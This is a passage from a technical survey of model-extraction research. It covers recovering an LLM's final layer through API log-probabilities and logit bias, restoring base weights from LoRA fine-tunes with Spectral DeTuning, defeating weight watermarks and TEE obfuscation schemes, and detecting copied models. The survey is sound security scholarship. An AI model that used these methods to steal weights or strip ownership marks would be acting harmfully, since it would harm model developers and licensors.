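| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

One passage in the paper says that both attacks worked on all five models, but the detailed results report a recovered matrix only for ada and babbage. For the other three, the researchers estimate the cost of extracting the matrix and say they did not carry out the extraction, in order to protect the weights.

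*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* checked its two recovered matrices by finding the matrix G that best aligned each one with the original, W. The remaining error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the paper's tests on open models, a randomly initialized matrix typically differed from the true weights by about 0.02. Fitting G can't explain such a close match, because W has many times more entries than G.

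The researchers also used the scores to identify what kind of normalization ada and babbage use. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the average, which removes one dimension. When the researchers subtracted the average list of scores, the rank dropped by one for both models, as expected with LayerNorm.

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights, or 1.9 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but their work was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

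In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently used the same principle. They collected nearly 6,000 probability lists from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the width at 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs could have raised the rank.

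That estimate is plausible, but the argument from powers of two is weak, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Finlayson and colleagues also guess that the model they measured uses about 7 billion weights at a time, because most known models of width 4,096 have about that many. This guess is further removed from the measurement, and they note that the total could be much higher if only part of the model is active for each token.

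They also found a use for the span that doesn't require finding W. Different models, and even successive training checkpoints of one model, have different spans, so a complete list of scores can identify the model that produced it. If the scores for a prompt change but the span doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers.

### What current services expose

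The 2024 results depended on two service features that together exposed complete lists of token scores. One returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities, for a few of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to ban unwanted words.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, Google and OpenAI both changed their services. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Recovery was still possible because a model's choice of token also depends on the adjusted scores, but without log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues' best method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would recover complete lists without logit bias.

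A provider can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide by adding rows to W and feeding them random noise, with little effect on its predictions.

OpenAI has since moved to models that reason before answering, and it restricts access to their log-probabilities further. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can get log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the original attack can't work on those two.

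OpenAI's technical reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists both log-probabilities and logit bias but warns that support varies by model. Listed features may also be unreliable. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users testing GPT-5 models with reasoning off usually got a log-probability for the chosen token but often got a server error when they asked for several alternatives.

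The documentation leaves open whether some current models still accept logit bias, so the slower method might still work on them. But the published recoveries were made on older models. OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage when the paper appeared, and it scheduled the chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown by October 2026.

### Below the last layer

Someone who knows the last layer up to a rotation can work out the final hidden states up to the same rotation. In June 2026 Khilar used a toy model to study what can be learned about the previous layer from these hidden states. The model has a residual stream of width 64 and a feed-forward layer with 32 tanh neurons, so the layer's first matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights. The layer's inputs fill only 8 of the 64 dimensions.

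Like the weights from pixels that are always black, each neuron's weights can change in the 56 unused dimensions without affecting the output. An unused dimension can involve several inputs at once. For example, if a neuron's two inputs always have the form (s, 2s), the incoming weights (3, 1) and (5, 0) both give 5s. Across the 32 neurons in Khilar's model, the 2,048 weights can vary freely in 32 × 56 = 1,792 dimensions, or 87.5 percent of the total. Khilar confirmed that layers with very different first matrices gave the same outputs to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

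This is consistent with the recovery of complete transformer blocks, because the attacker in those experiments could submit vectors in any direction, so every weight direction outside the known symmetries affected some output. In Khilar's model, nobody can produce an input outside the 8 dimensions.

The small set of inputs also makes the width harder to infer. The final hidden states span 40 dimensions, 8 from the inputs and 32 from the neurons, so the rank of the scores gives a width of 40 instead of 64. The hidden states lie on a curved surface of only 8 dimensions, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. Khilar estimated the surface's dimension at 7 to 8 by examining small neighborhoods of it. The gap between this estimate and 40 shows that a nonlinear layer has bent a low-dimensional set of inputs.

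Khilar argues that the attack stops at one layer because of hidden freedom of this kind, rather than the lack of a better technique. The toy model doesn't establish this for real language models. Its inputs fill only 8 of their 64 dimensions by design, and this source of freedom would disappear if they filled all 64. A language model has tens of thousands of token vectors and mixes them in many ways, so its layers may receive inputs in nearly every dimension. In directions where the inputs vary only slightly, as in some directions of GPT-2 Small's hidden states, the weights would be hard to measure but not strictly free.

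Carlini and colleagues give a different reason for stopping at the last layer: the earlier layers are nonlinear, so the same linear algebra doesn't apply to them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes complete weight recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights.

The free weights wouldn't prevent copying either, since any values for them give the right output on every input the model can receive.

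### Copying behavior without finding weights

Distillation copies a model's behavior without learning any of its weights. A developer collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student to give similar ones. Unlike Expand-and-Cluster, distillation doesn't search the student for the teacher's neurons. The student can have a different architecture and different starting weights, and nothing in its training pushes its weights toward the teacher's. Distillation needs only text answers, so removing log-probabilities doesn't prevent it.

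In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training other models on their outputs. Distillation doesn't require recovering any of the original model's weights.

Researchers disagree about how much a student gains this way. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which imitation mostly transferred a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. In their survey of extraction attacks, Zhao and colleagues cite research in which students surpassed their teachers on relevant benchmarks. Comparing weight files wouldn't settle this, because a student can learn a great deal from a teacher without ending up with similar weights.

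## Recovering a base model from its fine-tuned versions

A model's "original" weights can also mean its weights before fine-tuning. Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text, which produces the base model, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. If they publish only the fine-tuned version, people who download it don't know what the base model's weights were.

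If a developer publishes several fine-tuned versions of the same base model, comparing them can reveal the base model's original weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces a method called Spectral DeTuning that does this for versions made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with little compute. The method needs only the weight files and works without using data or running the models.

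### Low-rank changes

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a change BA to it, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so the change has rank at most r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 64, B and A together contain 524,288 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. After training, the developer can merge the change into W and release W′ = W + BA.

Anyone who has B and A can subtract BA from W′ to get W. The attack is meant for cases where only the merged matrices are public.

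### How many versions determine the base

In a small example, the base matrix is 3 × 3, with 1, 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three fine-tuned versions each add 9 to a different diagonal entry, a rank-1 change. Their diagonals are (10, 2, 3), (1, 11, 3) and (1, 2, 12).

An attacker who has only the first version and knows that r = 1 can subtract any rank-1 matrix from it and get a possible base. The second version rules out most of these candidates, but not all. For example, we can form a candidate by adding any number s to the entry in the top row and second column of the true base. The first version differs from this candidate only in the top row, and the second version only in the second column, so both differences have rank 1. The third version differs from the candidate in two separate rows and columns, so that difference has rank 2 unless s = 0.

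The same reasoning works for larger matrices and ranks. For a d × k matrix, a single fine-tuned version leaves r(d + k − r) free dimensions, which is the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices.

With two versions, the attacker can subtract one from the other to cancel the base. This leaves the difference between the two changes, which generally has rank 2r. Each possible base corresponds to a way of splitting this difference into two parts of rank r. Both parts must lie within the difference's 2r dimensions, where we can choose coordinates that turn it into the identity matrix. The identity splits into two parts of rank r exactly when one part is a projection, which preserves one r-dimensional subspace and sends another to zero. Choosing each subspace takes r² numbers, so the possible bases form a family of 2r² dimensions.

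Three versions generally leave only the true base. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the r-dimensional spaces spanned by the columns of the three changes, and suppose that a wrong candidate differs from the base by E. The first two versions force the columns of E to lie in the space spanned by C₁ and C₂ together. The other two pairs do the same for C₁ with C₃ and for C₂ with C₃. If the three spaces are independent, only the zero vector lies in all three combinations, so E must be zero. Three independent spaces need 3r dimensions, so this argument requires 3r to be no larger than the matrix width. (The rows also have to be independent, at least in pairs.)

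| Versions | Free dimensions for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 64 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 520,192 |
| 2 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 0 |

### Spectral DeTuning

Knowing that only one base fits doesn't tell the attacker how to find it. Spectral DeTuning alternates between estimating the changes and estimating the base, separately for each matrix:

1. Take the average of all the versions as a first guess at the base.
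2. Subtract the guess from each version and keep only the r strongest singular directions of the result. This is the estimated change for that version.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its version, and average what remains to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the 3 × 3 example, the average has the diagonal (4, 5, 6), so each entry is 3 too high. The first version minus this average is (6, −3, −3). Its strongest direction is the first entry, with size 6, and subtracting that from the first version leaves (4, 2, 3). The same step turns the other two versions into (1, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 6). The new average is (2, 3, 4), which is only 1 too high, and the next round reduces the error to 1/3.

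With two versions, the method's guess never moves from their average. The versions lie on opposite sides of it, so the two estimated changes are exact opposites (barring ties between singular values) and cancel in step 3.

Horwitz and colleagues found that the method converged slowly and inaccurately for high ranks. They therefore start by keeping one direction per version and double the number whenever progress stalls, up to r. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, this schedule raised the share of layers with a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less from under 40 percent to over 95 percent.

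The attacker doesn't need to know r in advance. If the differences between three versions have ranks 40, 40 and 64, the fine-tuning changes must have ranks 8, 32 and 32, because 8 + 32 = 40 and 32 + 32 = 64. A version of this calculation found the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried. They could also identify a model fine-tuned from a different base, because its difference from the others had full rank.

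### Results and failures

The researchers tested the method on an image classifier (ViT), on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the language model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned Mistral in two stages, first on example conversations and then on human-preference-style comparisons between answers, using a method called DPO. The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public online marketplace. The errors below are typical errors per weight, calculated from the reported averages:

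| Base model | r | Versions | Error of one version | Error of the average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 64 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 64 | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These figures average the logarithms of the layers' errors, so a few layers can have much larger errors. Still, the recovered models behaved almost exactly like the base models, and many of the recovered Mistral's answers matched the base model's word for word. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

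All three base models were already public, so the researchers could measure the errors. The experiments show that the method works, but they didn't expose a secret base model. In 2024, the researchers knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of one foundation model.

The paper's results fit the counting argument, though it doesn't prove that the base is unique. An attacker can measure how well a guess explains the fine-tuned versions, but not how far the guess is from the true base. In the Stable Diffusion tests, the logarithms of these two measures had a correlation of 0.994. If many different bases fitted equally well, a good fit wouldn't be such a reliable sign of a small error.

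The experiments used more than three versions because the search can fail even when three are enough to determine the base. Three independent ViT versions of rank 32 would have been enough, since 3 × 32 = 96 is far below the matrix width of 768. Yet with five versions the typical error was about 0.004, so the method had recovered almost nothing. A second set of runs, also labeled as using five versions, reduced the error at rank 32 to about 0.000015, still over a thousand times the error at rank 8. Six Stable Diffusion versions with mixed ranks, from 8 to 100, gave a lower typical error of 6 × 10⁻⁸.

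The changes may also be correlated. Averaging 12 versions with independent changes should divide the error by √12, or about 3.5, but for Mistral's first stage it only halved the error. The 12 versions were trained on random 80 percent samples of the same conversations, so they probably changed partly in the same way. This may be one reason the method needed so many versions.

### Why exact numbers are within reach

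Unlike an attacker limited to queries, one with the weight files can recover the base model's neuron order and scale, because every fine-tuned version inherited them. A reordered copy of the base doesn't fit the versions. Swapping even two neurons changes a weight matrix by a rank-1 matrix, so its difference from each version generally has rank r + 1 instead of r. The recovered matrix therefore has the base's weights in their original positions, apart from a small numerical error.

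Rounding can often remove that error too. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), numbers within about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of a weight of 0.01 round to the same stored value. That distance is about 7,000 times the larger of the two Mistral errors. If the base model used bfloat16, rounding the recovered weights to the nearest bfloat16 value would restore most of them exactly.

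The fine-tuned weights also need to be precise. *LoWRA-Bench*, the dataset that Horwitz and colleagues published for such attacks, stores the base matrices and the LoRA factors separately as 32-bit numbers. If a developer instead merged the changes into the base weights and rounded the result to bfloat16, the differences between versions would no longer have exactly low rank. But rounding would also undo many small changes. The typical DPO change to Mistral is 1 × 10⁻⁵, so most weights near 0.01 would round back to their base values, which an attacker could read directly from the file.

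### Possible defenses

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense but suggested changing training so that an attack would need an impractical number of fine-tuned versions. No later work appears to have extended the attack to work with fewer versions or with full fine-tuning.

The counting argument suggests one defense, which is to use the same fixed A for every version and train only B. For any matrix C of the right shape, W + CA then differs from each version by (B − C)A, which has rank at most r, so an attacker cannot rule out W + CA as the base, however many versions they have. This hides only part of W, however, because every version still acts exactly like the base on inputs that A maps to zero. With r = 64 and a width of 4,096, only 64 input directions stay hidden, although they are the ones that fine-tuning changed.

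Developers could also scramble each version's weights with a different symmetry before release, as *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) proposes to prevent people from combining models. The differences between versions would then no longer have low rank. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) undo such scrambling by aligning each model to its public base, but here the attacker doesn't have the base. The attacker might still succeed by aligning the versions to one another, but this would at best recover the base up to symmetry.

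### When fine-tuning changes everything

Ordinary fine-tuning trains all the weights and doesn't limit the rank of the change. *Structured Unrestricted-Rank Matrices for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found full-rank changes in fine-tuned text and image models. If any change is possible, any matrix could be the base, however many versions the attacker has. Recovery then has to rely on some regularity other than low rank.

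If the changes from fine-tuning are small and point in unrelated directions, averaging the versions would cancel much of them, though averaging 100 versions would reduce the error only tenfold. Shared changes don't cancel. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives distances between ten fine-tuned versions of one released model. One version was 6.34 from the released weights and 6.67 from a second version. If the second version had also moved by 6.34, unrelated changes would put the two about 9 apart. The shorter distance implies that the changes share a component of length about 4.2, and the average of any number of similar versions would remain at least that far from the base.

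Customers who license a model can use the same approach to remove the marks that identify their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that averaging several marked copies easily produces a model whose mark doesn't reliably match that of any copy. But the averaged model still contains the average of the marks, which *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses to help the owner trace the customers involved.

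Fine-tuning can also leave many weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared stored bfloat16 weights before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, left 36 to 92 percent unchanged, largely because many of its changes were so small that rounding erased them. The remaining changes can still have high rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) measured an average of 99.8 percent of full rank in one model with 8 billion weights, so Spectral DeTuning wouldn't apply.

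An attacker could instead look for the value that several versions share at each position. Five of the models that Zhu and colleagues studied came from the same 1.5-billion-weight base, and fine-tuning left between 36 and 54 percent of each model's weights unchanged. If the changes had been independent across models, only about 5 percent of the weights would have changed in all five. The true share is probably higher, because the five runs tended to change the same positions. An attacker could therefore recover many of the base's exact weights this way, but not all of them.

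Neither approach works with only one fine-tuned version, although it may still be possible to restore the base model's behavior. VentureBeat reported that in 2025 a researcher retrained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to act more like a base model. The retraining required only the released version, and nothing in it would return the weights to their values before fine-tuning.

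## Hiding weights behind symmetries and detecting copies

Fine-tuned versions of a base model inherit its neuron order and scale, so comparing them can reveal the base model. Anyone with a weight file can change the neuron order and scale, or rotate a transformer's residual stream. These changes disguise the positions and values of the weights but preserve the network's function and every invariant, which is a quantity that stays the same across all equivalent weight settings.

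### Matching three shuffled neurons

Take a layer of three ReLU neurons with two inputs and no biases. A copy lists them in a different order and multiplies their incoming weights by 10 (A), 2 (B) and 0.5 (C), with the outgoing weights adjusted to match:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Incoming weights at length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original A | (3, 4) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
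| Original B | (5, −12) | 1 | (0.38, −0.92) |
| Original C | (−8, 6) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Copy 1 | (−4, 3) | 6 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Copy 2 | (30, 40) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Copy 3 | (10, −24) | 0.5 | (0.38, −0.92) |

Dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their length removes the scale, and the last column then shows which neurons correspond. Copy 1 has a cosine similarity of 0 with A, −0.86 with B and 1 with C, so it is C. The lengths also give the scaling factors. A's incoming weights have length 5 in the original and 50 in the copy, so they were multiplied by 10. Rescaling doesn't change the product of this length and the outgoing weight, which for A is 10 in both files.

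Light fine-tuning doesn't prevent the match. If training changes (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9), the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.9996.

A real network has many sets of neurons or coordinates to match. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) counts 301 sets in GPT-2 Small, each of whose members can be reordered independently of the other sets. One set is the coordinates of the residual stream, and each of the 12 layers adds two sets for each of its 12 heads and one for its feed-forward neurons.

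### Why the number of orders is no protection

*TokenMark* (2024) proposes a watermarking method that uses a secret reordering, and argues that larger models are safer because they have more possible permutations. That number would matter if an attacker had to guess the whole order at once, but someone with a reference copy can test each neuron separately. In the same way, a lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, opening it takes at most 100 tries.

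A feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 units, so comparing every unit in one file with every unit in the other means computing about 121 million similarities. An assignment algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing, as it does for independently trained networks. The work grows only polynomially with the number of units, even though the number of possible orderings grows factorially.

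Without a reference, a thief can't determine the neurons' original order, but they don't need it to run the model, sell it or train it further. Extreme rescaling might disrupt further training, but the thief can rebalance the neurons without knowing their original scale.

### Ownership marks in the weights

Some owners hide a message, called a watermark, in a model's weights so they can later prove the model is theirs. In a 2017 scheme by Yusuke Uchida and coauthors, an extra term in the training loss pushes the averaged weights of one layer, multiplied by a secret matrix, toward a chosen string of bits. The owner reads the watermark by repeating the calculation on a suspect model's weights.

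The calculation depends on the order of the weights. For example, suppose the mark is the sign of each neuron's first incoming weight. The original network above gives plus, plus, minus, while the copy gives minus, plus, plus, so two of the three bits are wrong.

In *And Then There Were None* (2022), Yan, Pan and colleagues attacked white-box watermarks by changing neurons in ways that preserve the network's function. In a second study, *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), they added neurons that have no effect on the output. The watermarks from all nine published schemes they tested became unreadable, with error rates close to the 50 percent expected from random bits. One that had read "this is my signature" came out as gibberish. The attack required no training or knowledge of the watermark and didn't reduce accuracy.

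Removing the added neurons isn't enough to restore the mark. When Yan and colleagues merged neurons with proportional incoming weights and deleted those that canceled, 52 to 62 percent of the mark's bits were still wrong, because the original scale remained unknown. They note that an owner who has the original model can use it to recover the order and scale, and then the mark.

Later repairs also depend on some record of the original. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposed special inputs whose activations reveal the neurons' order. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, remove added neurons consistently across the network. They tested nine watermarks on four types of image network, all trained on MNIST. In every run, the repaired layers matched a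 clean reference copy except in the order and scale of their neurons, and the owner could verify the watermark.

Jiang and colleagues also report scores for cases where this comparison is unavailable or fails. Eight of the nine marks scored between 0.33 and 0.61, where random bits would score 0.5. The ninth, RIGA, scored at least 0.90. So the method removes the added neurons, but most of the marks can be read only with a reference. The method also doesn't carry changes of neuron order through attention layers, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

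An owner can instead use the symmetry as the mark. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, give each recipient a copy with its weights in a different order. Choosing one of 256 prepared orders records one byte, and two such choices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers record 64 bytes. To read a byte, the owner applies all 256 orders to the original weights and finds which result is closest to the copy. Every byte was still readable after either fine-tuning or setting half the weights to zero.

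This kind of mark doesn't affect the outputs, but a recipient who knows the method can remove it by reordering the neurons again, which doesn't affect the outputs either. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the owner could then tell that the file is a copy, but not who leaked it.

A watermark can also use invariants, as in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), so that reordering and rescaling can't erase it. However, if the weights are identifiable, adding the watermark must change the network's output on at least some inputs.

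### Scrambled weights with a secret key

Some developers run their models on customers' devices, where the device's owner can read the memory. They can hide the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read, but running a whole language model there is slow. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues measured 23.3 seconds per input for GPT2-XL in a TEE, compared with 4.3 seconds when an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) did the large matrix multiplications with unprotected weights.

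As a compromise, the TEE can give the GPU a scrambled matrix and keep the key. If the GPU holds the incoming weights of the copy above and the input is (1, 1), it calculates the sums −1, 70 and −14. The TEE divides them by the secret factors 0.5, 10 and 2 and restores the order, which gives 7, −7 and −2, the correct sums for A, B and C. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the TEE corrects only 768 numbers per token, while the GPU does about 590,000 multiplications.

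In this arrangement, the next layer's weights don't compensate for the scrambling, so the GPU's weights don't work without the key. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker who started training from the scrambled weights got a model only 0.64 times as accurate as one trained from queries alone. Defenders can't prevent someone from querying the model, so they aim to leave attackers with nothing better than queries. *MirageNet* (2026) describes the same goal.

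### Attacks that use a public relative

The protection fails if the attacker has a related model. Companies often make private models by fine-tuning public ones, which changes the directions of the weight vectors very little. Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.0006 between a private weight vector and the public vector it came from, compared with 0.80 for the next closest public vector. Reordering and rescaling preserve directions, so an attacker can match the private vectors to the public ones as we matched the three neurons.

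They tested five protection schemes and recovered over 99 percent of the hidden positions. They then adjusted the vector lengths by training on less than 1 percent as much data as the original task used. For a BERT model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, the copies were 90 to 92 percent accurate, compared with 91.9 percent with unprotected weights and 55.3 percent with queries alone.

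The proposed defense, ArrowCloak, also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each weight vector, which changes the weight vectors' directions. Against this defense, the same attack did only about 10 percent better than an attack using queries alone. With ArrowCloak, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input.

In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* how to break ArrowCloak using the scrambled weights and a public ancestor of the model, without querying the model itself. Every weight vector contains some of the same secret vector, so the attacker can estimate that vector from all of them together and remove it. The attack matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the positions, and the recovered classifiers agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs.

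ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. To prove this, they had to show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve LWE. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation in a form that looks like LWE, which doesn't show this.

Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but makes the TEE do more work. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512, the recovered BERT classifier's agreement with the original fell from 95.5 to 48.1 percent, about chance for a two-class task. They could still match 99.98 percent of the positions.

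A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found the same weakness in a family of schemes that combine reordering, rescaling, changes to a few entries and low-rank changes. None of these operations fully hides the directions. They broke LoRO, one of these schemes, which Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, had reported made inference only 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running everything in a TEE.

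### When secret scrambling can work

Adding an independent random number to every weight hides the matrix, but Zhou and colleagues point out that subtracting the effect of these numbers takes as much work as the original multiplication. Reducing this work requires a mask with some structure, which an attacker may be able to exploit. They propose mixing rows and columns in more complicated ways. Against this defense, their attack did no better on average than queries alone, but they didn't adapt the attack to the defense and don't claim that it is secure in general.

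Defenders are in a better position if the model has no public relative, for instance because the company trained it from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simple schemes may then be adequate, although they did not test this. The attacker would still have the correct weight vectors up to order and scale, but would need another way to work out how they connect to the next layer.

The TEE also has to keep the key secret, but Zhou and colleagues do not consider attacks that read secrets through the hardware's physical behavior. Some newer GPUs have protected areas, which could make scrambling unnecessary, but Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware.

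### Testing whether one model descends from another

An owner looking for copies can compare them with the reference, which a thief may lack. HuRef, a 2024 method by Boyi Zeng and coauthors, compares invariants of transformer weights. One invariant is EQKᵀEᵀ, where the rows of E are the token vectors and Q and K are a head's query and key matrices. It gives an attention score for every pair of tokens. Mixing the head's query and key coordinates or reordering the residual stream's coordinates doesn't change it.

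*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef on 48 models derived from six base families. HuRef identified the correct base every time, as did REEF, which compares activations. Two methods that train a model to give secret answers to certain prompts succeeded in only 52 and 58 percent of cases.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows how to change HuRef's invariants without changing the model's outputs. HuRef's product leaves out the normalization gains, so rotating the residual stream and resetting the gains can change the product. Multiplying the gains into Q and K before computing the product would prevent this.

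The paper's own tests use the arbitrary order of neurons. If two networks started from independent random weights, every order is equally likely, so randomly reordering one shouldn't systematically make the two files less similar. Files from unrelated models would be more similar in their existing order than in any of 999 random reorderings at most once in 1,000 cases, so this result gives a p-value of 0.001. The large number of possible orders makes an accidental match very unlikely, even though it doesn't protect a shuffled file. Tests of this kind found every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models.

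If someone has shuffled a copy's neurons, their order is no longer evidence of copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* therefore includes another test that matches neurons by their activations. This test still detected relatives of Llama-2-7B after the rotation that caused HuRef to fail.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reordered the feed-forward neurons in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Direct weight similarity lost more than 93 percent of its signal, while a score invariant to reordering changed by less than 10⁻⁷. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same contrast when it reordered attention and residual coordinates as well.

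An invariant can still change along degenerate directions that aren't symmetries, so a copier could change it by altering weights that hardly affect the model's outputs on ordinary inputs. Copiers can also change the architecture. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers, and notes that most tests assume the two models have the same structure. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing weight-based tests fail in many cases, so the perfect score on 48 models may not apply to other kinds of modification.

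Tests that use only outputs work even when the suspect's weights are secret, but they are less accurate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 59.5 percent of 163 models to the right family, compared with 18.4 percent expected by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) gave a related pair a higher score than an unrelated pair about 86 percent of the time. Such results might justify asking to see a weight file, but they are too unreliable to prove copying.

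Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, don't document what they were built from, and that people redo the analysis by hand for each dispute. Their tool compares samples of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading a full 15-gigabyte model. It gives a probability with its verdict and can leave a case undecided, which matters because a false match could lead to a false accusation.

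A correct match shows that two models share ancestry, but not necessarily that either developer copied the other. Both may have started from the same public model, with permission. The tests also miss distillation, which doesn't copy any weights.
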